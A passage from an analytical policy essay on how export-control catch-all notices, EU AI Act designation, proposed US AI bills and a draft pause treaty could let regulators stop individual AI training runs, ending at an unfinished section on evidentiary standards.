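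Under its conditions, EU001 does not authorise an export if "the exporter has been informed by the competent authority" that the items are or may be intended for one of the dangerous uses in Article 4, or if "the exporter is aware that the items in question are intended" for such a use. EU002, EU003 and EU004, which cover certain sales to four other countries, repaired goods and trade fairs, contain the same exceptions. Article 12(6) requires equivalent exceptions in any general authorisation that a member state creates.

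Suppose a Dutch company uses EU001 to export Annex I lasers to a buyer in Canada. The Dutch authority learns that the buyer may pass them on to a missile programme and informs the company. From then on, EU001 does not cover those lasers. They are still in Annex I, so the company has to apply for its own licence. The authority has not revoked or amended EU001, and every other exporter can continue to use it.

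A notice would have to do almost the same thing to a class-authorized training run. In the US rules, a separate section, § 744.21, overrides the licence exceptions. The EU puts the override in the permission itself, so an exporter who reads the conditions can see how it might lose the permission. A class authorization for medical models could likewise state that it does not cover a run once the regulator has informed the developer of a listed danger.

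The exception for awareness is stricter than Article 4(2). An exporter of an unlisted item who learns of a weapons use must report it and let the authority decide whether a licence is needed. An exporter using EU001 loses the permission as soon as it is aware of such a use, without any decision by the authority. The difference seems reasonable because governments have already judged the items in Annex I to be sensitive. The same reasoning would apply to large training runs during a pause, since they would be illegal without the class authorization.

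EU003, the authorisation for repaired or replaced goods, has another exception that would be useful for AI. An exporter may not use EU003 if it knows that the end use differs from the one in the original authorisation, even if the new use isn't dangerous. Under a similar condition, a developer who declared a model for reading chest scans would lose the class authorisation on learning that its customer wanted the model for something else, and the regulator would not need to prove that the new purpose was harmful.

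The EU reporting deadline would work less well for AI training. An exporter normally has 30 days after its first export under EU001 to notify the authority, although a member state may require notification or registration beforehand. If a class authorization gave developers 30 days from the start of training to report, the developer in the invented medical example could finish its run 13 days before the report was due.

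#### When the authority distrusts the exporter

Under Article 12(7), the authority may bar a company from EU001 and the other EU-wide permissions if it has "reasonable suspicion" about the company's ability to comply with their terms or with export control law. This test concerns the exporter, whereas the exceptions in Annex II concern the goods and their use. The authority doesn't have to link any particular shipment to a weapons programme. The word "ability" suggests that it could act even against an honest company that keeps careless records.

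After such a ban, the company can still export under individual licences or a global licence, which covers a category of items for several customers or countries. Article 12(7) sets no time limit on the ban. The authorities must tell one another which companies they have banned, unless the authority in a company's home country concludes that the company will not try to export through another member state.

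A training regulator could use both kinds of power. If there was evidence that one medical model would help to design poisons, the regulator could send a notice about that run and leave the developer's other runs alone. If the developer had understated its FLOP in earlier declarations, the regulator would have reason to doubt all its declarations and could require individual review for every run. Combining the two powers would be a mistake, because the regulator might then have to accuse a developer of unreliability to stop one dangerous run, or find a danger in each run of a developer it had caught lying.

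#### A British open general licence

The United Kingdom issues similar permissions, called open general export licences. In March 2020, Michel and colleagues summarised one that the British government had prepared for dual-use exports to EU countries and the Channel Islands after the UK left the EU. An exporter could not use the licence if the Secretary of State had informed it that the items were or might be intended for weapons of mass destruction, if it was aware of such a use, or if it had grounds for suspecting one. The same three conditions applied to parts for military goods illegally exported from the UK.

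The British licence's exception for suspicion required an exporter that suspected the use to stop relying on the general permission and seek an individual one. This goes further than EU001, which lets the exporter continue until it becomes aware of the use or receives a notice. For AI, the British version would protect better when the developer sees warning signs first. It would also put more pressure on cautious developers, who would have to give up the class authorization on evidence that a less careful competitor might ignore.

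### One regulation, 27 authorities

By May 2026, 16 member states had reported using Article 4(3) to impose a licensing duty based on suspicion, and 11 had not, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. The 16 include Belgium, where the duty applies in Flanders and Wallonia but not in the Brussels region. Of the EU's five largest economies, Italy has the duty, while Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands do not.

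The rules in the 16 states also vary somewhat. Most of the national entries repeat the regulation's phrase "grounds for suspecting", but Bulgaria's requires a licence where the conditions of Articles 4, 5, 9 or 10 are met and doesn't mention suspicion. Only ten states, again counting Belgium, report a duty based on suspicion for cyber-surveillance items. All ten also have the general duty under Article 4(3), while six others, including Austria and Finland, have only the general duty.

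Countries also attach different consequences to the same suspicion, most clearly in their rules for brokers, who arrange sales of goods between countries outside the EU. A broker with grounds to suspect a weapons use needs a licence in Italy and Hungary, but in Sweden and Finland the broker must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require one. The Netherlands reports that it prohibits technical help with weapons of mass destruction outright, while several other countries require a licence if the authority has informed the provider.

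A developer could exploit such differences more easily than a manufacturer. A pump maker would have to move its factory or find a partner abroad, whereas an AI company may be able to rent chips in another country within days. If several countries enforced a pause through their own regulators, they would have a strong reason to agree on what a developer must do when it suspects a dangerous use, even if each regulator kept its own power to send notices.

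### How authorities share notices and refusals

A notice binds only the exporter that receives it. If the Italian authority informs a pump supplier in Milan about a suspicious buyer, the buyer can try to order the same pump from a company in Spain. The regulation reduces this risk by requiring authorities to share information, but their duties differ for notices and licence refusals.

After imposing a licence requirement under Article 4, a member state must immediately inform its customs service. It must also give the other member states and the Commission the relevant details, in particular about the items and end users, unless it considers this inappropriate because of the nature of the transaction or the sensitivity of the information. The other states must give the details "due consideration" and pass them to their own customs services, but they don't have to send a matching notice. If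 an authority acted on secret intelligence, it can withhold the details, and a company in another member state may never learn of the danger.

The rules on refusals are stricter. An authority that refuses a licence must notify all the others. Before deciding on a licence, an authority must check whether any other has refused an essentially identical transaction, meaning one with the same customer and items with essentially identical characteristics. If so, it must consult the state that refused, which has 10 working days to say whether it considers the transaction the same. If the authorities need more information, they can extend that period by up to 30 working days. The authority consulting the other state may still grant the licence, but it must explain its decision to the Commission and every other member state. Authorities also review refusals every three years.

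These checks begin only when an exporter applies for a licence. The pump is unlisted and Spain does not require exporters to apply on suspicion alone, so the Spanish company would have no reason to apply unless it knew about the weapons use or received a notice. The system therefore relies on Spanish officials reading the Italian refusal and acting on it before the pump leaves.

A country that goods pass through can also intervene. Suppose a German company sends an unlisted machine through the port of Rotterdam, and Dutch officials have information suggesting it is meant for a missile factory. Under Article 21, the Netherlands can hold the machine, but it must consult the German authority without delay. Germany has 10 working days to respond, or up to 30 in exceptional circumstances. If it decides not to act, or doesn't reply in time, the Dutch must release the machine immediately.

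This arrangement would suit AI training, because the developer and the data centre are often in different countries. The country hosting the data centre could stop a run briefly, but the developer's own regulator would still decide on the licence. The automatic release would also prevent an indefinite hold. But a regulator that was slow or reluctant to act could let a dangerous run resume by not answering.

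### What the EU figures leave out

According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), member states recorded 133,470 authorisations and notifications in 2024, for exports worth €77.6 billion. About 85% of these entries involved a standing permission: 89,388 came under EU general authorisations and 23,406 under national general authorisations. Only 18,549 were individual licences. The equivalent of 415 full-time staff administered the controls across the EU, and they probably could not have examined every export separately.

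Member states refused 487 transactions, worth €0.2 billion. If all the refusals concerned individual licence applications, authorities turned down about 2.6% of those they decided. This is a fairer comparison than the Commission's, which puts the refusals at 0.01% of the value of all EU goods exports, because most of those exports never needed a licence.

It is much harder to tell how many of these cases began with a notice. The report values individual authorisations for "Other/non-listed items" at €3.2 billion, 9% of the total. That category mixes unlisted goods with other items and doesn't separate licences under Article 4 from those required by national lists. For cyber-surveillance, the European Commission reports 320 applications, 293 licences and 13 refusals, down from 20 refusals in 2023. These figures combine listed and unlisted products, so they don't show how often authorities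 used Article 5.

The report doesn't give the number of notices sent, refusals that followed a notice, or companies banned from general authorisations under Article 12(7). It records 270 infringements of the rules in 2024, up from 192 the year before, but not how many involved an exporter who ignored a notice. The public therefore can't judge how often authorities use their notice powers or how often the suspicions behind the notices prove justified.

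Individual cases are also difficult to study because the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish a notice to a single exporter. It does require the Commission to publish national control lists, which is why Germany's rules on fermenters and quantum computers are available in detail. The American notice about the H20 chip became widely known because Nvidia reported it to investors. A small European manufacturer with no shareholders to inform could receive a notice and lose the sale without either becoming public.

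## Who could issue such a notice for an AI training run

Export law covers only exports, transfers and support for a dangerous use, so it rarely applies to a company that trains a model in its own country for its own use. The EAR do treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee in the United States as an export, so BIS might have some authority over a run staffed partly by foreign engineers. But the developer could avoid that authority by reassigning the engineers, which would not make the run any less dangerous.

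*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter in June 2026 requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. The report is unconfirmed, but even if it is right, an export licence governs where a model may be sent, so Anthropic would still have been free to train its next model in the United States.

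A notice about domestic training therefore needs its own law. The European Union has a power that comes close, and there are others in proposals by American politicians and in the draft pause treaty. These powers differ in who decides, what the decision covers, what justifies it, and whether it can single out one developer.

### Designation under the EU AI Act

The European Commission can already single out one AI model that falls below a published limit on training computation. The AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act presumes that such a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. Under Articles 51 and 52, the Commission may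 also designate a model trained with less computation if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Article 90 allows the panel to send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel has to give its reasons and describe the relevant facts. An alert doesn't bind the Commission, which may respond by demanding documents from the provider or evaluating the model. Suspicion is therefore enough to start an inquiry, but a designation has to rest on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

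- the number of parameters in the model;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used for training, which the Commission may estimate from cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and how well it learns new tasks;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access;
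- the number of registered end users.

A training regulator could borrow many of these criteria. The evaluation criterion would catch a model that an unpublished technique had made far more capable than expected from its FLOP count, and the reference to biological sequences would cover a model of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. But evaluation results and user numbers exist only once there is a model to test or sell. On the tenth day of a 17-day run, the Commission would mostly be judging size, data and type of output, the same features that a class authorization would use.

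None of the criteria concerns what a customer plans to do with the model, so the Commission would have the same grounds for designating a drug designer's model and a poison maker's identical one. The criteria also cover only general-purpose models, so a model that only predicts toxicity is probably too narrow to designate, however harmful it might be.

#### What designation does to the developer

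A designated provider must test its model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It doesn't have to apply for a licence or stop training. A provider that expects to pass 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, but can continue training while the Commission considers the notification.

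The Commission's strongest power over these models is to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one from the market. That power would have little effect on a company that kept the finished model for its own research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so it is doubtful how far the Commission could intervene in a training run whose developer did not plan to sell anything.

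A provider may ask the Commission to reassess a designation no sooner than six months after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. These waits are tolerable when the consequence is extra testing. If designation also stopped training, each wait would be more than ten times as long as the invented medical developer's 17-day run.

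The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. General-purpose models with systemic risk are a separate category, and the amendments appear to have left the designation procedure and the qualified alert unchanged.

The Act thus gives the Commission only part of a catch-all power. The Commission can single out a model below the size limit after assessing it individually, but it can't then require the developer to get permission to train.

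### What the US bills could stop

Three bills to regulate frontier AI were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026, and none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which already includes BIS, and give the government power to block dangerous models. Congress may take the bills more seriously from January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill, but that the White House may respond coolly.

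Blocking a model can mean stopping its release or its training. A notice about a training run requires the power to stop training, which only some of the proposals include.

#### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The clearest example is in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, section 8 of the July version would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict one developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. "Development" would naturally include training, and covering internal use would close the gap that a company could exploit under the AI Act by never selling its model.

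The Secretary would need a written finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and the model contributes in one of three ways. The model could help someone build or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or assault, or escape the control of its developer or user.

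In urgent cases, the Secretary could issue a provisional 45-day order based on a preliminary determination. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

An order under Section 8 could stop one named developer's run, as a catch-all notice is meant to. But an export notice makes the company apply for a licence, while Section 8 doesn't require the developer to apply for anything. The government has to keep proving its case, and training can resume if it fails to renew an order in time. This seems right for a law that treats training as ordinary commercial activity. During a pause, though, the run is legal only because of an exception, so lawmakers could reasonably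 ask the developer to show that the exception still applies.

The July bill also has a rough equivalent of the EU's qualified alert. The largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a licensed private body with access to their records. If the organisation determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. Smaller developers would have no such organisation, so the government would need to learn of the danger some other way.

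#### A size limit that misses most permitted runs

Section 8 applies only to frontier models, which the bill defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is a hundred times the draft treaty's Strict Threshold and more than three hundred times the size of the invented medical run. If Congress had passed the July bill and a pause then came into force, every new model that the pause allowed would be too small for an emergency order. The bill would let the regulator raise the threshold by rule, but not lower it to cover those models.

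The one important exception is retraining. The bill counts the original training run along with any later substantial modification, so a model that passed 10^26 operations years ago is still a frontier model when a developer retrains it. Suppose a company fine-tunes such a model on chemistry data with 5×10^22 FLOP. The draft treaty would allow that run, subject to inspection, because it is below the separate cap on post-training, but the Secretary could suspend it under Section 8. These runs may deserve more attention than new small models, since a modest amount of training on top of a very capable model can produce something dangerous. A law on catch-all notices could adopt the same rule and count all the training that went into the finished model.

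Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress later gave a training regulator its own notice power, it would have to amend this clause or choose a different ground for notices about retrained frontier models. Otherwise a developer could argue that the regulator lacked the authority to act.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards, though it keeps a power to block dangerous models. It leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revision.

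#### Limits on growth in the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican, would also allow the government to halt a model in an emergency. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announced the bill's outline in November, described "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The word "targeted" suggests orders against particular models. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that "a serious and immediate danger" has no stated measure, so an official under pressure would have to judge what counts as danger.

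The draft has another provision that might suit a pause better. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to developing them. Computation is an input, so CAISI could presumably hold a company to a limit on training without waiting for an emergency. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The provision could therefore cover a run likely to automate AI research, at least for frontier models, unlike a notice power confined to weapons.

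Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal use and release, so officials might learn of a problem early. The emergency orders would be available almost immediately after the law passed, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem.

#### Proposals that wait for release

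According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a full licensing system in which an advanced model needs approval before release. The government would not need to call in individual developers, because every covered developer would already have to apply. But a licence to release comes after training, so a company could complete a dangerous run, fail to get approval, and still have the model on its servers, where employees could misuse it or someone could steal it.

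Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the administration's arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that the government had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A developer can't rely on a class authorization without knowing which runs need individual review, so a regulator that wanted to use both approaches would have to publish the boundary between them.

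A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 also covers only release and use, not training. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington could halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, but a court would make the decision. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

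Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), went further the following month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for a government power to block risky training, along with risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. He also wants a "speed limit" on AI systems that help build their successors, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model takes part in that work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

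The essay is an early outline of legislation that leaves lawmakers to write the legal test for blocking a run and the procedure afterwards. Amodei also rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, so the government would hold this power while frontier training is normally legal. The proposal therefore resembles a class authorization with a catch-all, in that companies may train without a licence until the government has a reason to stop one of them. Amodei would apply this to the largest runs, whereas a regulator under a pause would apply it to the small runs that remain.

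### Pause orders in the draft agreement

The treaty text by Scher and colleagues also covers smaller runs. Under Article IV(2)(e), if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can order a pause in "a training run or class of training runs". The order could therefore stop the training of one developer's medical model or of all medical models. It has no fixed expiry and lasts until the technical body considers the work safe to continue.

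The agreement doesn't define "worrisome". The term would clearly cover a half-trained model that gives good advice on nerve agents, but it is unclear whether it would cover one that is learning faster than its developer predicted. The vagueness lets the technical body react to behaviour that nobody foresaw, but a developer could not tell from the agreement when it risked a pause.

The word also covers only the model's capabilities or behavior. If the technical body learned from an informant that the medical developer's customer made chemical weapons, but the partly trained model looked entirely normal, Article IV(2)(e), read strictly, would not permit a pause. Export law easily covers this case because its test is the intended use.

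The technical body's power to pause a run also depends on what "monitoring indicates". In the draft, this condition is easy to meet for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, because the technical body sees the code and data beforehand and can demand checkpoints during training. If a government added a full class authorization and dropped the monitoring to save effort, the technical body would keep its power to pause but would seldom have the information needed to use it. A class authorization should therefore keep the right to demand checkpoints even if it removes the approval requirement.

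#### One country's veto

The United States and China are the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and each can veto any decision by the technical body. Inspectors from both countries must approve a run before it starts, so either country can block it alone. Once the run is under way, the technical body can pause it, but either country can use its veto to cancel the pause.

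If the developer in Texas had started its medical run with both approvals and the technical body then paused it, the American government could veto the pause. Chinese inspectors, who could have blocked the run a week earlier, could do nothing more under Article IV. Class authorization would make this worse, because it removes the early stage at which one country's doubts are enough to stop a run. The drafters could correct this by exempting pause orders from the veto for a short period, as they partly do for emergency changes to the thresholds.

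#### Runs below the Monitored Threshold

A pause order cannot apply to a run of less than 10^22 FLOP. Article IV(3) permits these runs "without oversight or approval", and the power to pause runs appears in a paragraph about larger ones. The hypothetical developer's 512 chips could finish a run just below this limit in under 14 hours. A cluster of that size would have to be in a monitored facility, since the agreement allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside one. Inspectors there might therefore notice something alarming about a run they had no authority to stop.

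The only remedy in the text is Article III(4)(d), which gives the Director-General, who heads the technical body, an emergency power to move the thresholds for thirty days. The Director-General can also use this power to change the cluster size above which chips need monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. A member of the Executive Council might be able to use the general veto to cancel a change before the thirty days are up, since the draft doesn't clearly exempt emergency changes.

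If the Director-General used this power to lower the Monitored Threshold to 10^21 FLOP because of one suspicious run, the change would also cover many university projects, since sixteen H100s running at full speed reach that figure in about 18 hours. Each project would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and the suspicious developer might finish its run in the meantime. Scher and colleagues' draft would need an extra clause to allow a notice to that developer alone.

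That clause would weaken the guarantee of freedom from oversight, which lets researchers plan small experiments without thinking about the treaty. Limiting notices to a few named dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, would preserve most of that freedom, because ordinary researchers would have no reason to expect a notice.

### Choosing an authority to send it

A national regulator is in the strongest practical position to issue such a notice. It can order a developer or data centre on its own territory to stop, and its courts and police can enforce the order. It can also use secret information from its own intelligence services without showing it to another government.

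Countries would still have to decide which national body should hold the power. The main US bills favour the Commerce Department, a sensible choice for notices because BIS already sends them and knows where many advanced chips go. But Commerce also has a duty to promote American business, so its officials may hesitate to stop a successful company. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would instead give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, so intelligence officials would be involved from the start.

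A state government could also issue a notice. Bureau of AI reports that California's November 2026 recommendations include the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. But a developer in San Francisco could rent chips in Nevada, and state officials would rarely have the secret information that might justify a notice. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress should control frontier AI because the technology is central to national security and foreign relations. That argument is strong for notices under an international pause, since a mishandled notice could cause a dispute with China.

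A national regulator may protect its own companies. An international body would be less tempted to, and could apply one standard to everyone. It would also see declarations from many countries, so it might notice that the same customer was ordering similar models from three developers. But it would depend on national governments to carry out its orders. Finke assumes, as the more pessimistic case, that the parties to an agreement can't halt one another's AI development and comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke also cites proposals under which countries would hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could stop it by withholding them. Other countries could then enforce an international notice without the host government's cooperation. Finke warns, however, that a country is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, and few governments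 would want other countries to be able to shut down their data centres.

Finally, a national regulator could send the notice at another country's request. If Chinese officials had evidence against the medical run in Texas, they would give it to the American regulator, which would decide under American law whether to send the notice. The developer would deal with one authority and could challenge the notice in American courts. China would have its concerns considered without gaining power over American companies.

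The regulator would need to answer such requests within a day or two and order a short hold in the meantime. The EU's rule for goods in transit normally gives the home authority 10 working days to reply. That would be too slow for AI, because the medical developer would complete about 82% of its run in those two weeks. The regulator should also have to give reasons for a refusal.

This arrangement seems the most workable of the three. Each country would pass its own law allowing notices for the same listed dangers, with no minimum run size, and would promise to answer requests from the others. The international body could keep its power to pause the runs it monitors, as a check on a regulator that refused a request without good reason. This check would work only if the regulator's own government could not immediately veto the pause. The arrangement would work badly when the requesting country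 had learned of the danger through spying. China, for example, would have to tell the American regulator enough to justify a notice, and might let the run continue rather than reveal its source.

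## How strong the evidence must be

A law that let a national regulator send notices about class-authorized runs would have to specify which dangers justify a notice and how sure the regulator must be that such a danger exists. Lawmakers can decide the two separately. For example, they could limit notices to chemical weapons dangers but allow them on slight suspicion, or include any threat to national security but require near-certainty.

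### Which risks could justify a notice

Article 4 of the European Union's export regulation (2021) limits notices to the three dangerous uses it lists. The US Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign parties it names, is much more open-ended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports* (2008) lets the US government list a foreign party for any activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests. The rule's five examples, such as supporting terrorists, are only illustrative. When commenters asked for narrower limits, the bureau replied that it would be impossible to describe every relevant action in advance and counterproductive to try.

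This makes sense for a list of foreign customers, who were never promised American goods. But developers could not rely on a class authorization if the regulator could call in a run over anything contrary to the national interest. A training law would do better with a closed list. As an illustration, it could allow a notice when the evidence points to one of these risks:

- The developer or a customer intends the model for a purpose outside the class, such as designing poisons with a model declared for drug discovery.
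- The run uses a forbidden training method.
- The developer is using more compute than it declared, perhaps by splitting the run between two data centres.
- A checkpoint has a dangerous capability named in the law, such as giving working instructions for a nerve agent.
- The model is likely to reach a barred user through sale, theft or shared access.
- The developer is obstructing checks on the run.

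The purpose and diversion grounds come almost directly from export law, where the test is who will use an item and for what. The capability ground doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so it would cover an honest developer whose drug-discovery model turned out to be good at designing toxins. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes a capability ground but no purpose ground.

The obstruction ground adapts one of the five Entity List examples. The Bureau of Industry and Security can seek to list a party that prevents officials from checking what happened to exported goods (an end-use check) by refusing access, lying or stalling. The proposed version also covered information that officials could not verify, but the final version requires a link between the party's conduct and the failure of the check. A training regulator should require the same link. Otherwise, a developer could receive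 a notice because an inspector failed to understand its logs.

EU and US rules both cover items intended "in part" for a forbidden use, and lawmakers would also need to be careful with that phrase. A furnace usually has one buyer, but a language model may have millions of users, and a few of them will probably want help with weapons. If those few users were enough, the regulator could send a notice about almost any general-purpose model. The law could instead require the forbidden use to be a substantial purpose of the run.

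A run with a forbidden purpose, a forbidden method or undeclared compute already breaks the conditions of its class. If the regulator could prove the breach, it could treat the run as illegal and would not need a notice. The notice is useful when the regulator has some evidence of a breach but can't yet prove it, so its value depends heavily on how much evidence the law requires before the regulator can issue one.

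### What existing standards require

Existing laws use at least seven wordings for how strong the evidence must be. This section groups them by who has to apply them, because they can't be ranked reliably by strictness from their wording.

| Wording | Where it appears | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| "are or may be intended" | EU export regulation, Article 4(1) | The authority, when it informs an exporter |
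| "unacceptable risk" | US notice powers, including § 744.21(b) | BIS |
| "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" | US Entity List rule of 2008 | A committee of US government departments |
| "reason to suspect" | EU AI Act, Article 90 | The scientific panel that alerts the Commission |
| "grounds for suspecting" | EU export regulation, Article 4(3), where national law adopts it | The exporter |
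| "aware" | EU export regulation, Article 4(2) | The exporter |
| "knowledge" | EAR, including § 744.21(a) | The exporter |

A company subject to a standard for exporters must act without waiting for the government once the standard is met, and may break the law if it gets this wrong. A standard for an authority determines when officials may make someone apply for a licence, which is a milder consequence. In 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that a party could be put on the Entity List without having violated any US law, and that a violation would probably call for other measures, as well or instead. A notice to an AI developer would not be an accusation of an offence either, so the regulator could reasonably act on less evidence than a prosecutor would need.

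#### Tests for the authority

Article 4(1) of the EU rules uses the phrase "are or may be intended" for what the authority tells the exporter. It doesn't specify how much evidence the authority needs first, so the phrase doesn't set a low standard of evidence, even though almost any pump *may* be intended for a weapons plant.

The test in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* is "unacceptable risk", which combines likelihood with seriousness. BIS might tolerate a 40% chance that some printers will end up in a barracks but not a 5% chance that a shipment will help to make nerve gas. BIS also applies the phrase on different scales. Under § 744.21(b), it can describe a single sale. In its November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS found an unacceptable risk of diversion in five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand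 and Brazil) and required licences for advanced chips going there, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements. The same document also describes the risk in these countries as "higher-than-normal", from which an exporter could not derive a probability.

Under the Entity List test, officials must be able to state particular facts about the party, so even a strong hunch isn't enough. The facts must give reasonable cause to believe that the party has been or is involved in harmful activities, or that it poses a "significant risk" of becoming involved. The Bureau of Industry and Security was still using this formula in September 2025. Because a belief about a risk is sufficient, the committee can list a party that it thinks will probably do no harm. The test therefore doesn't clearly require a higher probability of harm than "unacceptable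 risk" does, though it does require a better explanation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left open what counts as a specific and articulable fact. One commenter, who had worked in government on licence applications, called much of the intelligence poor or outdated and wanted to exclude reports more than two years old or not certified by the Director of National Intelligence. BIS refused, because fixed limits could exclude reliable information and the committee could judge reliability case by case. It still listed the facts requirement among the safeguards against capricious decisions. Refusing fixed limits seems right, since an old report about a chemist's employer may be good evidence, but the facts requirement is a safeguard only if someone checks the facts.

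The 2008 rule doesn't allow BIS to list US persons. A training regulator that adopted the rule's test would apply it to domestic companies, which might reasonably expect more protection than a foreign buyer gets.

#### What it means for a developer to know

Under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), an exporter's knowledge of a fact includes being aware of a high probability that it is true. The Bureau of Industry and Security can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. According to Compliance & Enforcement, a blog hosted by New York University, the high-probability standard is aimed at wilful blindness and has been in the EAR since 1996. US anti-bribery law has used it since 1988, partly to catch companies that pay bribes through agents and avoid asking what the agents do with the money.

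The same words can mean different things in different rules. The EAR definition treats "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of knowledge. The U.S. Treasury's *Knowledge* (2024), a definition from its rules on American investment in sensitive foreign technology, lists "reason to know" as an alternative to actual knowledge and awareness of a high probability. "Reason to believe" counts as knowledge for an exporter, but nothing in the Entity List rule suggests that the committee's "reasonable cause to believe" requires the same high probability.

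In 2004, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to clarify its definition of "knowledge". Its *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" and asking what a reasonable person in the company's position would conclude. BIS said this would not change current practice because, in its experience, companies already treated a fact that was more likely than not as highly probable, and a company with reason to suspect a problem would either apply for a licence or give up the sale.

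Exporters disagreed. In a 2006 notice with the same title, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported 18 comments, nine of them from associations. The most common opinion about the new definition was that it changed the substance of the rule. BIS concluded that the proposal would neither clarify exporters' responsibilities nor make the rules more effective, and withdrew it. It would be rash to assign percentages to all seven wordings when an agency and the companies it regulates can't agree on whether "high probability" differs from "more likely than not".

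Under the EU regulation, "grounds for suspecting" must be a lower standard than being "aware", because Article 4(3) lets member states add a duty for exporters whom Article 4(2) doesn't reach.

An authority can also change what companies know by issuing a general warning. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes BIS guidance warning companies that certain Chinese chips, including some Huawei Ascend models, had probably been made in violation of the EAR. A training regulator could similarly warn every developer that a particular customer was buying models for a weapons programme. A developer that kept training for that customer could no longer claim ignorance, even if it had never received an individual notice.

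### How often a warning would be right

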